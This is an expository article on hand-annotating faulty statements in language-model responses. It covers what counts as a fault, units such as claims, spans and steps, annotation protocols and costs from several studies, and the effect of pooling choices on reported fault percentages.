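# Marking faulty statements in language-model answers by hand: how fault rates are measured and what they show

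## What is a faulty statement, and why mark it by hand?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a prompt. A long response usually mixes sound statements with faulty ones. A fault is a statement that is false, lacks support in the agreed source, or does not follow from the reasons given for it. People can look for faults by checking each statement and marking the ones that fail. The fault rate is the share of examined units that are faulty, such as "12% of claims". Researchers often call faults "hallucinations", though they disagree about how much that word covers.

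A single verdict of right or wrong on a whole answer doesn't show how much of it is faulty. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial systems for short biographies of 183 people, and annotators checked each piece of information against Wikipedia. A biography from the ChatGPT of that time contained about 35 pieces of information, and Wikipedia supported 58% of them on average. Few such biographies would pass a test that required every piece to be correct. Min and colleagues introduce their method with an example in which Wikipedia supports 66.7% of the pieces in one biography and 10% in another, but an all-or-nothing rule scores both as zero.

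### Kinds of fault

The simplest kind of fault is a factually false statement. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, paid annotators to mark mistakes in computer-written basketball reports. In their worked example, the report gives Monday as the day of a game that was played on Wednesday.

Often the model has a document to work from, and the annotator may instead check whether the response keeps to that document. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives some very short examples. If the document says someone ate a pizza and the summary says they threw it away, the summary contradicts its source. If the document mentions only ordering the pizza and the summary calls it yummy, the summary has added something unsupported. Even a true statement can be faulty under this rule, as when a summary calls water odourless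 but the passage says water has a smell.

So the annotator needs to know both the reference source (the document, database or body of evidence to check against) and the rule for using it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define two rules for questions that come with short reference answers. Write *R* for the reference answers and *c* for a claim in the response. The faithfulness rule marks the response if *R* fails to support at least one *c*. The factual-correctness rule marks it only if *R* contradicts some *c*, or if some *c* is a specific factual claim and is untrue. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and the reference answer is "Canberra":

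| Response | Faithfulness rule | Factual-correctness rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | Sound | Sound |
| Canberra, founded in 1913 | Fault | Sound |
| Canberra, founded in 1850 | Fault | Fault |
| Sydney | Fault | Fault |

The rules part company only over the true extra detail. Neither rule lets the correct city excuse the wrong founding date.

Which rule is better depends on the use. Thomson and Reiter preferred to judge sports reports by truth in the world, because they thought this was closer to what readers want and easier for annotators who know the sport. Doctors may want a stricter rule. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, one call described a patient with cirrhosis and an altered mental state. The model's summary included hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that liver disease can cause, though nobody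 on the call had named that diagnosis. The raters labelled such inferences hallucinations but did not report them as inaccurate.

A response can also reason badly from true premises. Take "Some mammals lay eggs, and the platypus is a mammal, so the platypus lays eggs." All three statements are true, so an annotator who looked each one up would find nothing to mark, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. More often the bad inference also produces a false conclusion, as when a summary turns "penguins cannot fly" into "no birds can fly", another example from Bao and colleagues. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of long research reports written by AI agents, lists several such faults: swapping cause and effect, merging separate facts into one misleading claim, and dropping the qualifiers from a finding.

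Finally, a true statement can still mislead. An investment assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risks. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this paltering. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses "pragmatic distortion" for true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. A statement can mislead this way without anyone intending it. In Thomson and Reiter's basketball example, the text says that a player scored 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added" 15, which suggests they were teammates, although Thomas played for the other team.

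Faults of this kind are hard to count because the annotator has to judge what a reader would conclude. Liang and colleagues asked people to label responses for paltering and three related faults: empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With agreement this low, a percentage of "misleading statements" is much less trustworthy than a percentage of wrong dates.

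### Statements that do not fit

Much ordinary text can't be checked for truth. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) excludes advice, fiction, opinions and figures of speech, such as a comparison of a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. The number of checkable claims depends heavily on the task. GPT-4 produced 2.31 per sentence when continuing non-fiction books but 0.03 when writing creative stories. If uncheckable statements counted as faults, nearly every story would be marked faulty.

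Other statements look checkable, but annotators can't find evidence that settles them. When annotators compared 320 extracted claims with Google search results, they found support for 55%, a contradiction for 2.8%, and inconclusive evidence for the remaining 42% or so. Song and colleagues reasonably merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" group, so most of the claims in that group were unconfirmed rather than shown to be false. Thomson and Reiter instead gave annotators a separate "not checkable" label for statements about matters such as what the players were worried about. This label accounted for 6 of the 418 errors in their 21 stories, and they suspected that most such statements were wrong.

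Studies also differ on how to classify wrong answers given with doubt. The annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) counted a fabricated claim as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact, but recorded a wrong answer as an ordinary error if the model signalled doubt.

Omissions cause a different problem because there are no words to mark. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that scores well for accuracy. It says that Mary lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen. To count omissions, someone has to decide what the response should have contained. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a paper on summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, uses a fixed list of fields and counts an omission when the patient's record has evidence for a field that the summary does not document. Omissions can matter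 more than the faults in the text. In the study of physicians' calls, raters described more omissions of useful details than outright misstatements.

### Claims, sentences, spans and steps

Annotators also need a unit to mark. Four are in common use: the atomic claim, the sentence, the span and the step. An atomic claim is a short statement of one piece of information that a reader can judge true or false by itself. A span is a stretch of words that the annotator highlights as faulty. A step is one part of a written chain of reasoning, usually a sentence, line or paragraph.

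In the sentence "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911," the part about Warsaw is true, but the part about the prize is false, because Curie's 1911 prize was in chemistry and she won the physics prize in 1903. Three annotators can find this same mistake and report different fault rates. One who marks whole sentences finds one faulty sentence out of one, or 100%. One who splits the sentence into two atomic claims finds one faulty claim out of two, or 50%. One who highlights only the word "Physics" marks one word in fifteen, or about 7%. Sentences that mix correct and faulty information are common. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported ones.

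Each unit has drawbacks. Annotators don't have to split whole sentences, which is partly why Huang and colleagues chose them, but under their rule one faulty part makes the whole sentence count as faulty. Splitting a sentence can destroy its meaning. Song and colleagues cite a sentence about the precedent that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set for later ones, which loses its point when broken into separate facts. Splitting can also produce trivial or redundant claims, which lower the fault rate without improving the response. One automatic method they tested turned a remark about a museum called Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that Longwood House is a place.

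Spans locate a fault more precisely, though their edges are uncertain. Under the annotation guide in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), annotators mark the minimum number of characters that would need editing or deleting to make the answer correct. This rule does not always determine which words to mark. In the Curie sentence, changing either "Physics" to "Chemistry" or "1911" to "1903" corrects the claim. Other guides call for wider spans. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) pooled six sets of hand-marked responses and found that some tended to have minimal highlights and others broad ones.

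Steps are the natural unit to mark when studying a model's reasoning. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) distinguishes several ways a step can fall short. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing earlier explains where the 42 came from, even if the addition is correct. A step can also be true and coherent but contribute nothing to the final answer. Whether that counts as a fault depends on the annotators' instructions.

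### FaithBench and harmless additions

An unsupported statement is not always a harmful one. FaithBench, which Bao and colleagues first released as a preprint in October 2024, was an early attempt to build that into the labels. Its annotators read summaries of short passages, highlighted every suspect span, and chose among three labels:

- *Questionable* covers cases where readers could reasonably disagree. The passage has a train 2 hours 45 minutes late; the summary has it almost 3 hours late.
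- *Benign* means a clear addition that common knowledge or sound reasoning backs up. The passage mentions President Biden, and the summary supplies the first name.
- *Unwanted* means that the span contradicts the passage, or that it is neither in the passage, nor inferable from it, nor factual. The yummy pizza belongs here.

Most of the eleven annotators were specialists in detecting hallucinations. About half were graduate students and the rest were machine-learning engineers. At least two people read each summary.

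Bao and colleagues had ten models summarise the same passages and ran five automatic detectors on the summaries. They kept only the passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. They reasoned that software already catches the obvious faults, so expert time is better spent on the disputed ones. After they removed garbled passages and ones that needed specialist sports knowledge, 750 summaries of 75 passages remained.

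The results depended heavily on which labels were counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an unwanted span in 48% of its summaries, which tied it for third place among the ten models. Counting questionable and benign spans as well raised its figure to 83% and dropped it to seventh. For about a fifth of its summaries, the worst that the annotators found was a benign addition, so a reader who saw only the 83% would get a poor and rather unfair impression of the model. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the model went wrong on ordinary summaries, because the sample consists of passages picked for being difficult to judge.

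### Other ways to judge a response

The most common alternative is to grade only the final answer, which is quick and enough for some purposes. But a wrong step can lead to a right answer. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that grading outcomes cannot separate systems that reason soundly from systems that exploit shortcuts. This limitation matters most when somebody will reuse the steps, for instance to teach from them.

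Another option is to ask people for an overall rating. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, two clinicians scored each summary from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness. A completeness score can reflect omissions that marking misses. But a correctness score of 3 does not show where the mistake is, and it could mean one serious error or several trivial ones.

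Marking by hand is also expensive. Thomson and Reiter put the cost for a 300-word story at about $30 plus half an hour of a researcher's time. Avoiding this expense is the main reason to use a model judge, a language model that marks or grades responses in place of a person. Min and colleagues ran an automatic version of their method on 6,500 biographies, which they estimated would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. The prompt for a model judge still has to specify what counts as a fault. Valjakka and colleagues found that most of their pairings of judge and answering model came closer to human labels of factual correctness when the prompt asked for factual correctness rather than faithfulness.

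Researchers usually test an automatic measure by comparing it with hand labels. Thomson and Reiter designed their protocol partly for this purpose, and FaithBench serves it too. Weaknesses in the hand labels therefore affect the test. A measure scores higher if it repeats the annotators' mistakes and lower if it catches a fault they missed.

This does happen, though how often is less certain. Huang and Lane looked at 2,524 human-marked spans that their best-balanced detector had missed entirely, and attributed 64% of them to human labelling error. A language model made that classification and no expert checked it, so the figure is only a rough guide. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had people inspect the suspicious cases. Among 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, they found 117 with wrong labels and 159 that were ambiguous. Correcting the wrong labels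 and removing the ambiguous examples moved one specialised checker from second place to fifth.

Experts also make mistakes when they mark statements. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from research reports in their own fields, and hid among them some claims whose correct labels were already known. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They then reviewed disputes in which increasingly capable AI agents challenged the existing labels and supplied evidence. After four rounds, their accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%.

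## How do annotators find and mark each fault?

Some annotators read the response from beginning to end and highlight the words that are wrong, as in the basketball study by Thomson and Reiter. Others work through a list of atomic claims that a person or a program has extracted from the response and look for evidence on each one, as in *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023). With both methods, most of the effort goes into finding evidence and deciding what counts as one fault.

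### Highlighting faults in basketball reports

Thomson and Reiter took 21 reports of real games, averaging 289 words, seven from each of three neural text generators that predate today's chatbots. They recruited markers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each candidate first marked a report whose faults the researchers already knew, and qualified by finding at least 70% of them. Of the 18 people who tried, ten made no effort, four found too few faults, and one qualified but took no further work. The remaining three, all men between 30 and 60 who regularly played or watched basketball, each marked all 21 reports.

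The annotators worked in an ordinary Word document. For every fault they highlighted the words, chose one of six categories and wrote a correction. Thomson and Reiter kept the categories simple because people in their pilot studies had struggled with more linguistic ones, such as "incorrect referring expression". The final list contained 418 faults, or about 20 per report:

| Category | What it covers | Faults |
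| --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect number | Numbers in digits or words | 184 |
| Incorrect name | People, places, organisations, days of the week | 105 |
| Incorrect word | Any other wrong word, such as "strong" for a poor first half | 80 |
| Context | Wording that leads the reader to a false conclusion | 19 |
| Not checkable | Statements that are impossible or too slow to check | 6 |
| Other | Anything else | 3 |
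| No majority | Faults that the annotators put in different categories | 21 |

Thomson and Reiter merged the three sets of marks themselves, following the majority. They first corrected differences caused by annotators not following the instructions. For example, the guide counts two faults in "Boston won the rebounding battle 30-20" if both numbers are wrong, so they recorded two even where an annotator had marked the pair as one. After this, the most common disagreement was that one annotator had not marked something the other two had. When Thomson and Reiter looked at these cases, most seemed to be real faults that the third annotator had missed.

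This is a good reason to use more than one annotator, though three don't catch everything. If each annotator only just meets the 70% standard and notices any given fault with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the probability that at least two of the three notice it is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 0.78. A majority vote would therefore miss more than a fifth of the faults. The real figure could be better, because these three may have scored well above 70%, or worse, because all annotators tend to miss subtle faults. Thomson and Reiter also tried five annotators, which raised the cost without changing the results much.

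Each annotator earned $8 per report, or roughly $20 an hour if a report takes 25 minutes. Three annotators plus Amazon's 20% fee cost $28.80, hence the figure of about $30 per text. The protocol also worked on a larger scale in *Generation Challenges* (Thomson and Reiter, 2021), where the same three people marked 90 reports for a competition between fault-finding methods, taking 20 to 30 minutes on each.

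Thomson and Reiter judge statements by whether they are true in the world, not by whether the generator's input data support them. For example, one report says that the Suns will next play away against the Boston Celtics. The generator had no data about the next game, so this was a guess, but the annotators would not have marked it if it had been right. Or suppose the data record a home game for Memphis without naming the arena, and the report says that the teams played in Memphis. An annotator who marks everything missing from the data would have to mark this every time. Under Thomson and Reiter's rule, it is a fault only if the game took place somewhere else, which is rare.

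Their rule also has a practical advantage. Generators may receive different input data, so checking statements against that data would require a separate display for each generator. The drawback is that made-up statements that happen to be true don't count as faults, so the fault rate underestimates how often a system makes things up.

### One wrong name or two wrong numbers

In their pilot studies, Thomson and Reiter found sentences with more than one reasonable correction. An example might be "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds", if Williams scored 14 points and had 1 rebound while another player, Solomon Hill, scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds. An annotator can make the sentence true either by changing 30 to 14 and 6 to 1, which counts as two wrong numbers, or by changing "Lou Williams" to "Solomon Hill", which counts as one wrong name.

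Annotators following the guide choose the version with the fewest corrections, so they mark one fault in this sentence. This makes counts more consistent, but it doesn't show what went wrong in the generator, which may well have been producing a sentence about Williams. An automatic checker that Thomson and Reiter tested usually flagged several wrong numbers in such cases, so they had to count those reports as matches by hand to score it fairly.

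Two corrections can still tie. "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points" becomes true if the annotator changes either the team to the 76ers or the player to Josh Richardson. For the 2021 competition, Thomson and Reiter added an order of preference among categories, with names first and numbers second, but this doesn't settle the Embiid example because both corrections replace a name. Two annotators can therefore highlight different words and both be right, though the number of faults is the same either way.

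Longer sentences are harder to mark. In one report from the competition, a sentence says that the only other Toronto Raptor to reach double figures was "Dwyane Dragic", who doesn't exist, and then gives a string of statistics. Two annotators decided that the sentence was about Goran Dragic, who played for the other team, and counted seven faults. The third decided that it was about Lou Williams, who did play for the Raptors, and had to correct seven numbers, for nine faults in all. The fewest-corrections rule favours the count of seven. Thomson and Reiter admit that searching through every possible repair for the shortest one is a lot to ask of annotators.

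Some sentences have so much wrong with them that specific faults are hard to pick out. Annotators in the pilot study struggled with one that describes "a commanding Game 1 loss" that gave the Suns a 118-0 record in a playoff series, although the game was not a playoff game. Thomson and Reiter considered a "nonsense" category but decided that it would be too hard to define. The number of faults marked in such a sentence therefore depends a good deal on how patiently the annotator examines it, and a very bad sentence might receive fewer marks than a mediocre one.

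Differences in the length of the highlight caused less trouble. One annotator might mark "Boston Celtics" and another "the Boston Celtics", or one "on the road" and another "road". Thomson and Reiter treated such marks as the same if the underlying fault was clearly the same. Ignoring these differences is fine for a count of faults, but not for a study that reports the share of faulty *words*.

Thomson and Reiter left open how to mark some faults. If a report wrongly names the Bucks and then calls them "they", the pronoun could count as a second fault. If a report says a player "led the bench" when he started the game and played badly, that could be one fault or two. Some people also take a basketball team's "frontcourt" to mean three players, while others take it to mean two. Thomson and Reiter tried adding a glossary but dropped it because annotators don't look up words they already know.

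### Checking a response claim by claim

A basketball report is mostly about one game, and a fan with a statistics website can check nearly all of it. A chatbot's responses can be about anything. Wang and colleagues broke the job of checking them into eight steps:

1. Split the response into atomic claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It does not have a king" becomes "Canada does not have a king".
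3. Set aside whatever does not need checking, such as opinions, questions and remarks like "As a language model, I cannot...".
4. Gather evidence on each remaining claim.
5. Decide whether each piece of evidence supports the claim, partly supports it, refutes it or is irrelevant.
6. Label the claim true, false or lacking enough evidence.
7. Correct the false claims by replacing or deleting words, or delete the whole claim.
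8. Put the claims back together as a corrected response.

Step 2 is harder than it looks. The same response about Canada says that Queen Elizabeth II is also the queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms. A reader who sees only that sentence cannot tell which realm "other" excludes. Wang and colleagues suggest rewriting the claim to say that she is queen of 16 realms including Canada, so the annotator must notice that the original implied a total of 16.

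Step 5 needs the "partly supports" label because one claim can still contain several facts. For example, a claim might state that Elon Musk is the CEO, founder and chief engineer of SpaceX, when the passage supports only the first role. An annotator in a hurry could mark this as full support.

The annotators were ten researchers familiar with fact-checking, from master's students to professors. They worked in pairs. Each person marked alone, then the two discussed their differences to reach agreement, and a third person joined in for the evidence labels. They discarded any case on which they could not agree. They finished each stage before starting the next, so that both partners judged evidence for the same list of claims.

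ChatGPT proposed the claims, a search program supplied about five passages for each, and the annotators edited the results. The final set has 94 ChatGPT responses with 678 claims, of which 661 needed checking. The annotators labelled 159 of these (24%) false and could not settle another 30 (about 5%). These rates do not describe ChatGPT's ordinary performance, because Wang and colleagues deliberately chose bad responses. Some came from users who had posted ChatGPT's mistakes on Twitter. For others, the researchers used an automatic version of FActScore, the measure from the biography study by Min and colleagues, and kept responses in which it found support for less than a fifth of the claims.

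For 222 of the 661 claims, the annotators could not reach a verdict from the search results supplied and had to search for themselves. Of those claims, 125 were true, 76 were false and 21 remained unsettled. An annotator who relied only on the supplied results and marked every unsupported claim as a fault would have wrongly marked the 125 true claims, nearly as many as the claims that were actually false. Many of the 125 concerned specialist knowledge, or facts little known outside a particular country or company.

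Without the software, annotating a 120-word response with about five bullet points took around 1.5 hours, and a 400-word response with ten took more than 4 hours, especially if the annotator did not know the subject. With the software, a response of 50 to 150 words took 15 to 30 minutes. Thomson and Reiter's annotators needed about 25 minutes for 289 words. Per word, checking a ChatGPT response without the software took about nine times as long, though Wang and colleagues also asked their annotators for evidence labels and a rewritten response.

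Automatic splitting and searching saves time, but Wang and colleagues warn that it may bias the annotations. An annotator who starts with ChatGPT's list of claims can add a missing claim only if they notice that it is missing.

### When every claim is true and the text is false

Checking claims separately can also miss faults in how the claims fit together. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example of a short biography of Dick Hanley, written by the model Llama-2-13b-chat, which says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has a swimmer named Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and an American football figure of the same name who died in 1970. A checker who takes the claims one at a time finds no fault, because each is true of one of these men, but together they describe a man who never existed.

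Their alternative, D-FActScore, adds a step before the checking. Annotators read the paragraph, put aside anything they know about the name, and decide how many different people the paragraph appears to describe. They match each person to one Wikipedia page and check every claim about that person against that page only. The score is the share of all claims that the matching page supports. In the Hanley biography, everything appears to concern one man, so annotators use only one page, which can support the swimmer's birth or the footballer's death but not both.

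Chiang and Lee hired three freelancers with fact-checking experience to mark 300 biographies, 100 from each of three models, by both methods. Subtracting the scores from 100 gives the share of claims without support:

| Model | Any Wikipedia page may support a claim | Only the matched person's page may support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 5.2% | 21.6% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 8.1% | 16.8% |

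Llama scores better than Tulu when any page can support a statement, but worse when the page has to be about the right person. After reading the biographies, Chiang and Lee concluded that Llama was good at copying sentences from the documents it had received, while Tulu was better at distinguishing people who share a name. Changing the marking rule alone had a large effect, though it would presumably be much smaller for biographies in general, because Chiang and Lee deliberately chose names that several people in Wikipedia share.

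Annotators who highlight faults in the full text are more likely to notice ones of this kind. The basketball studies have a "context" category for them. In the 60 reports that Thomson and Reiter analysed for their competition, 50 of the 51 context faults involved players, typically ones who seemed to be on the wrong team. But reading the whole text only helps if the annotator suspects a problem. A basketball fan knows which team each player is on, but hardly anybody knows that there are two Dick Hanleys, so Chiang and Lee gave their annotators the Wikipedia pages of everyone who shared the name.

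Even D-FActScore misses false connections between true claims. Chiang and Lee give the example that Tokyo has about 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are correct, but the second does not explain the first. Wang and colleagues describe a similar gap in their own method, which cannot detect when the steps of a recipe are in the wrong order. Annotators need separate rules for marking inferences to catch these faults.

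### Outside sources and dates

More recent studies put tighter limits on what annotators may use as evidence. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that estimates how uncertain a model is about each part of its response. To identify which parts were wrong, five annotators recruited from a university judged 400 spans each. They saw the user's question and the full response with the span highlighted, then marked the span correct or incorrect. They had to support every judgement with an outside source, such as Wikipedia, an academic publication, an official record or a verified news outlet, and could not cite the response itself. They judged 18.6% of the 2,000 spans incorrect.

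The study also shows why an outside source matters. Its automatic labels came from comparing each response with 20 others from the same model to the same question, on the theory that a model's responses conflict when it is uncertain. Annotators still found that 8.6% of the spans that the other responses mostly agreed with were wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute these cases to false claims that the model repeats every time, which comparing its responses with each other cannot expose.

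The design's weakness is that only one annotator saw each span. Requiring a citation makes careless guesses less likely, but it doesn't show whether a second annotator, using a different source, would have reached the same verdict.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, chose the sources in advance. They collected 170 responses to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. For each claim, three professional annotators received up to ten web pages from 1,397 approved domains, which belong to bodies such as government offices, universities, companies and news organisations. The list left out two fact-checking sites because their articles might state the verdict. The annotators recorded the page and passage they relied on, and the time. If the evidence refuted a claim, they also highlighted the smallest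 span that, if rewritten, would make the whole claim correct.

Each label also carries a date, because a claim such as "Alice is the CEO of Company X" can be true in January and false in June. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time. Two annotators who check the same claim a year apart may disagree even though neither made a mistake.

Limiting the sources makes it easier for others to trace a verdict, but leaves more claims undecided. In this study, 29% of the 1,913 claims ended as "not enough information", although almost all of them had pages to check. In Factcheck-Bench, where annotators could keep searching, the figure was about 5%. The two studies used different questions, so the source limits may not explain the whole gap, but they probably explain a good part of it.

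Niwa and colleagues also needed a special rule for claims that something has not happened. One example is the claim that Japan's weather agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. The annotators labelled such a claim supported if none of the ten web pages mentioned the event. It is hard to think of a better rule, but the lack of a mention in ten pages is fairly weak evidence that something did not happen.

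The contract cost $14,632, or $7.50 per claim for three annotators who each spent about three minutes on it. That is $86 per response, nearly three times the price for a basketball report.

### Recruiting, training and paying annotators

The more specialised the responses, the harder it is to find people who can check them. To check AI-written research reports, Huang and colleagues recruited current PhD students with first-author publications and reviewing experience in the field. They preferred students to professors because senior researchers in a pilot had often paid less attention to fine details. Even a small mismatch in expertise made checking slower and less accurate, for example when someone who worked on training language models by trial and error checked a report about language models that look up documents. So each expert wrote six research questions in their own area, received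 reports that answered them, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about.

This makes it difficult to have several people mark the same text. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, a second annotator from a slightly different area often deferred to the first, which increased their agreement but not their accuracy. The researchers relied instead on their hidden test claims, which made up a quarter of what each expert saw. The experts knew about these tests and that full payment depended on passing them. The work took more than 400 expert-hours.

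Training usually combines written instructions with some practice. Huang and colleagues' experts did a short exercise on general topics to learn the definitions. Chiang and Lee gave their freelancers two test examples and discussed any answers that differed from the expected ones. For *VISTA* (2025), a study of claims in conversations, linguistics undergraduates received written instructions and a video.

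Some projects also hide which model wrote what, so that a model's reputation does not affect the marks. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), two experts per field marked claims from two models in shuffled order without knowing the source. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), annotators went through the guidelines in a workshop and learned the models' names only after all the marking was done.

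Annotators' pay varies widely. The highest pay rate here comes from *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), in which fact-checkers and doctors reviewed the marks that a first group of annotators had made on medical responses.

| Study | Annotators | Pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* | Experts in each field | None (volunteers) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Recruits from a university | $100 gift card for 400 spans |
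| Chiang and Lee | Freelance fact-checkers | $2 per biography, about $24–40 an hour |
| *VISTA* | Linguistics undergraduates | $200 for under seven hours |
| Huang and colleagues | PhD students | About $30 an hour |
| *Beyond Majority Vote* | Medical students and experts, first marking | Over $18 an hour |
| *Beyond Majority Vote* | Fact-checkers, reviewing | $30 an hour |
| *Beyond Majority Vote* | Doctors, reviewing | $130 an hour |

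Wang and colleagues report that an unaided check of 120 words took 1.5 hours, which would cost $195 per annotator at the doctors' rate. This helps to explain why studies with expert annotators tend to be small, and why many of them use software for the splitting and searching. Money and qualifications don't guarantee accurate marking. Huang and colleagues' PhD students had chosen their own topics and stood to lose pay, but they still did poorly on the hidden claims when they worked alone.

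### What others need in order to repeat the marking

To repeat a study, another team needs the responses, the prompts, the exact model version and an account of how the researchers picked the sample. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for bad responses, so a team that followed all eight of their steps on ordinary ChatGPT responses should expect a much lower fault rate.

The team also needs the full instructions, including the rulings on awkward cases. A new annotator told only to "mark every factual mistake" would not know to count a wrong "30-20" as two faults, or to change Lou Williams's name instead of his statistics. *VISTA* withheld its training video to preserve anonymity, so nobody else can train annotators in quite the same way.

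For each verdict, a study should give the source, the passage and the date. Niwa and colleagues released the web addresses and the quoted passages, but not the full pages, because others hold the copyright. If a page later changes or disappears, another team can still read the passage the verdict was based on, but not the text around it.

Each annotator's separate marks should be available, because the rule for merging them can change the result. If one annotator finds evidence against a claim and the other two find nothing either way, Niwa and colleagues count the claim as false, because they let a verdict with evidence override "not enough information". Thomson and Reiter use a majority rule, which leaves out a fault that only one of three annotators marks. With the separate marks, readers can apply either rule and see how much the fault rate changes.

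Labels can also change after publication. Huang and colleagues attach a written reason to every label so that others can challenge it, and they keep numbered versions of the labels with a record of the changes. Researchers need to state which version they used, since the same program can get a different score after labels are corrected.

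## How is a fault percentage calculated?

The fault rate is the number of units that annotators marked as faulty divided by the number they examined. The same marks can give very different percentages, depending on what the numerator and denominator include.

Suppose a response about a lighthouse has 160 words in 8 sentences and makes 20 claims. Three of the claims are false: the opening date, the builder's nationality and the range of the lamp. They appear in two sentences that total 40 words, and 8 of those words are wrong.

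### One response, five percentages

| What the annotator counts | Formula | Fault rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims | False claims ÷ all claims = 3/20 | 15% |
| Sentences | Sentences with a false claim ÷ all sentences = 2/8 | 25% |
| Wrong words | Wrong words ÷ all words = 8/160 | 5% |
| Words in faulty sentences | Words in those sentences ÷ all words = 40/160 | 25% |
| Whole responses | Responses with a false claim ÷ all responses = 1/1 | 100% |

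The two 25% figures match only because the faulty sentences are of average length. If they contained 60 words in total, the share of words in faulty sentences would be 37.5%.

The sentence rate depends on how the faults are distributed. It would be 12.5% if all three false claims were in one sentence and 37.5% if each were in its own, though the claim rate is 15% either way. The word rate depends on how many words the mistake takes up and how much of the surrounding text the annotator highlights. An annotator who marks whole phrases might highlight 16 words here instead of 8, which doubles the rate even though the faults are the same. The whole-response rate is useful only over many responses.

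Claims that annotators can't settle are another problem. Suppose the annotator also finds two claims about the lighthouse that the sources neither support nor contradict. The claim rate is 3/20 = 15% if these claims count as sound, 3/18 = 17% if the annotator leaves them out, and 5/20 = 25% if they count as faults. The gap can be much larger in real data. Song and colleagues' annotators found a contradiction for 2.8% of claims and inconclusive evidence for about 42%, so the same three methods give fault rates of 2.8%, about 5% and about 45%.

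### Pooling claims or averaging responses

With more than one response, there are two ways to combine the results. Let there be *k* responses, and let response *i* have *nᵢ* claims, of which *fᵢ* are faulty:

- Pooled rate = (*f*₁ + … + *f*ₖ) ÷ (*n*₁ + … + *n*ₖ)
- Averaged rate = (*f*₁/*n*₁ + … + *f*ₖ/*n*ₖ) ÷ *k*

Suppose the model also writes a short response with 4 claims, 2 of them false. Pooling the claims gives 5 false out of 24, or 21%. Averaging the two responses' rates, 15% and 50%, gives 32.5%. The pooled rate is lower because the lighthouse response has five times as many claims and so counts five times as much.

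The pooled rate is the chance that a claim picked at random from all the text is faulty. The averaged rate is the chance that a claim is faulty if you first pick a response at random and then pick a claim at random from it. The averaged rate is closer to the experience of someone who reads one response, but very short responses can distort it. A response with a single false claim and no others counts as 100% faulty and affects the average as much as a response with 50 claims.

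The two rates agree if all responses have the same number of claims, or if long and short responses are equally error-prone. Otherwise, readers need to know which rate a study used. Descriptions of the same measure can also differ. Min and colleagues define FActScore as an average over responses, while *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes it as the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, which, read literally, is the pooled rate.

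### From faulty claims to faulty responses

A low claim rate can go with a high response rate. Suppose each claim is faulty with probability *p*, and therefore sound with probability 1 − *p*. If faults are independent, all *n* claims in a response are sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 2% of claims are faulty and faults occur independently, a response with 20 claims has a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, chance of containing at least one fault. The chance is 10% with 5 claims and 64% with 50.

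Faults usually aren't independent, though. For example, 1,000 responses with 20 claims each might contain 400 false claims. If the faults were independent, about 332 responses would have at least one false claim. If the false claims came four to a response, only 100 responses would have any, or 10%. That share could be as low as 2%, if 20 responses were entirely false, or as high as 40%, if no response had more than one false claim.

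An exact version of the formula does without the assumption of independence. If every response has *n* claims, and the faulty responses contain *m* faults each on average, then

response rate = *np* ÷ *m*.

In the example *np* is 0.4. Groups of four make *m* equal to 4, which gives the 10%.

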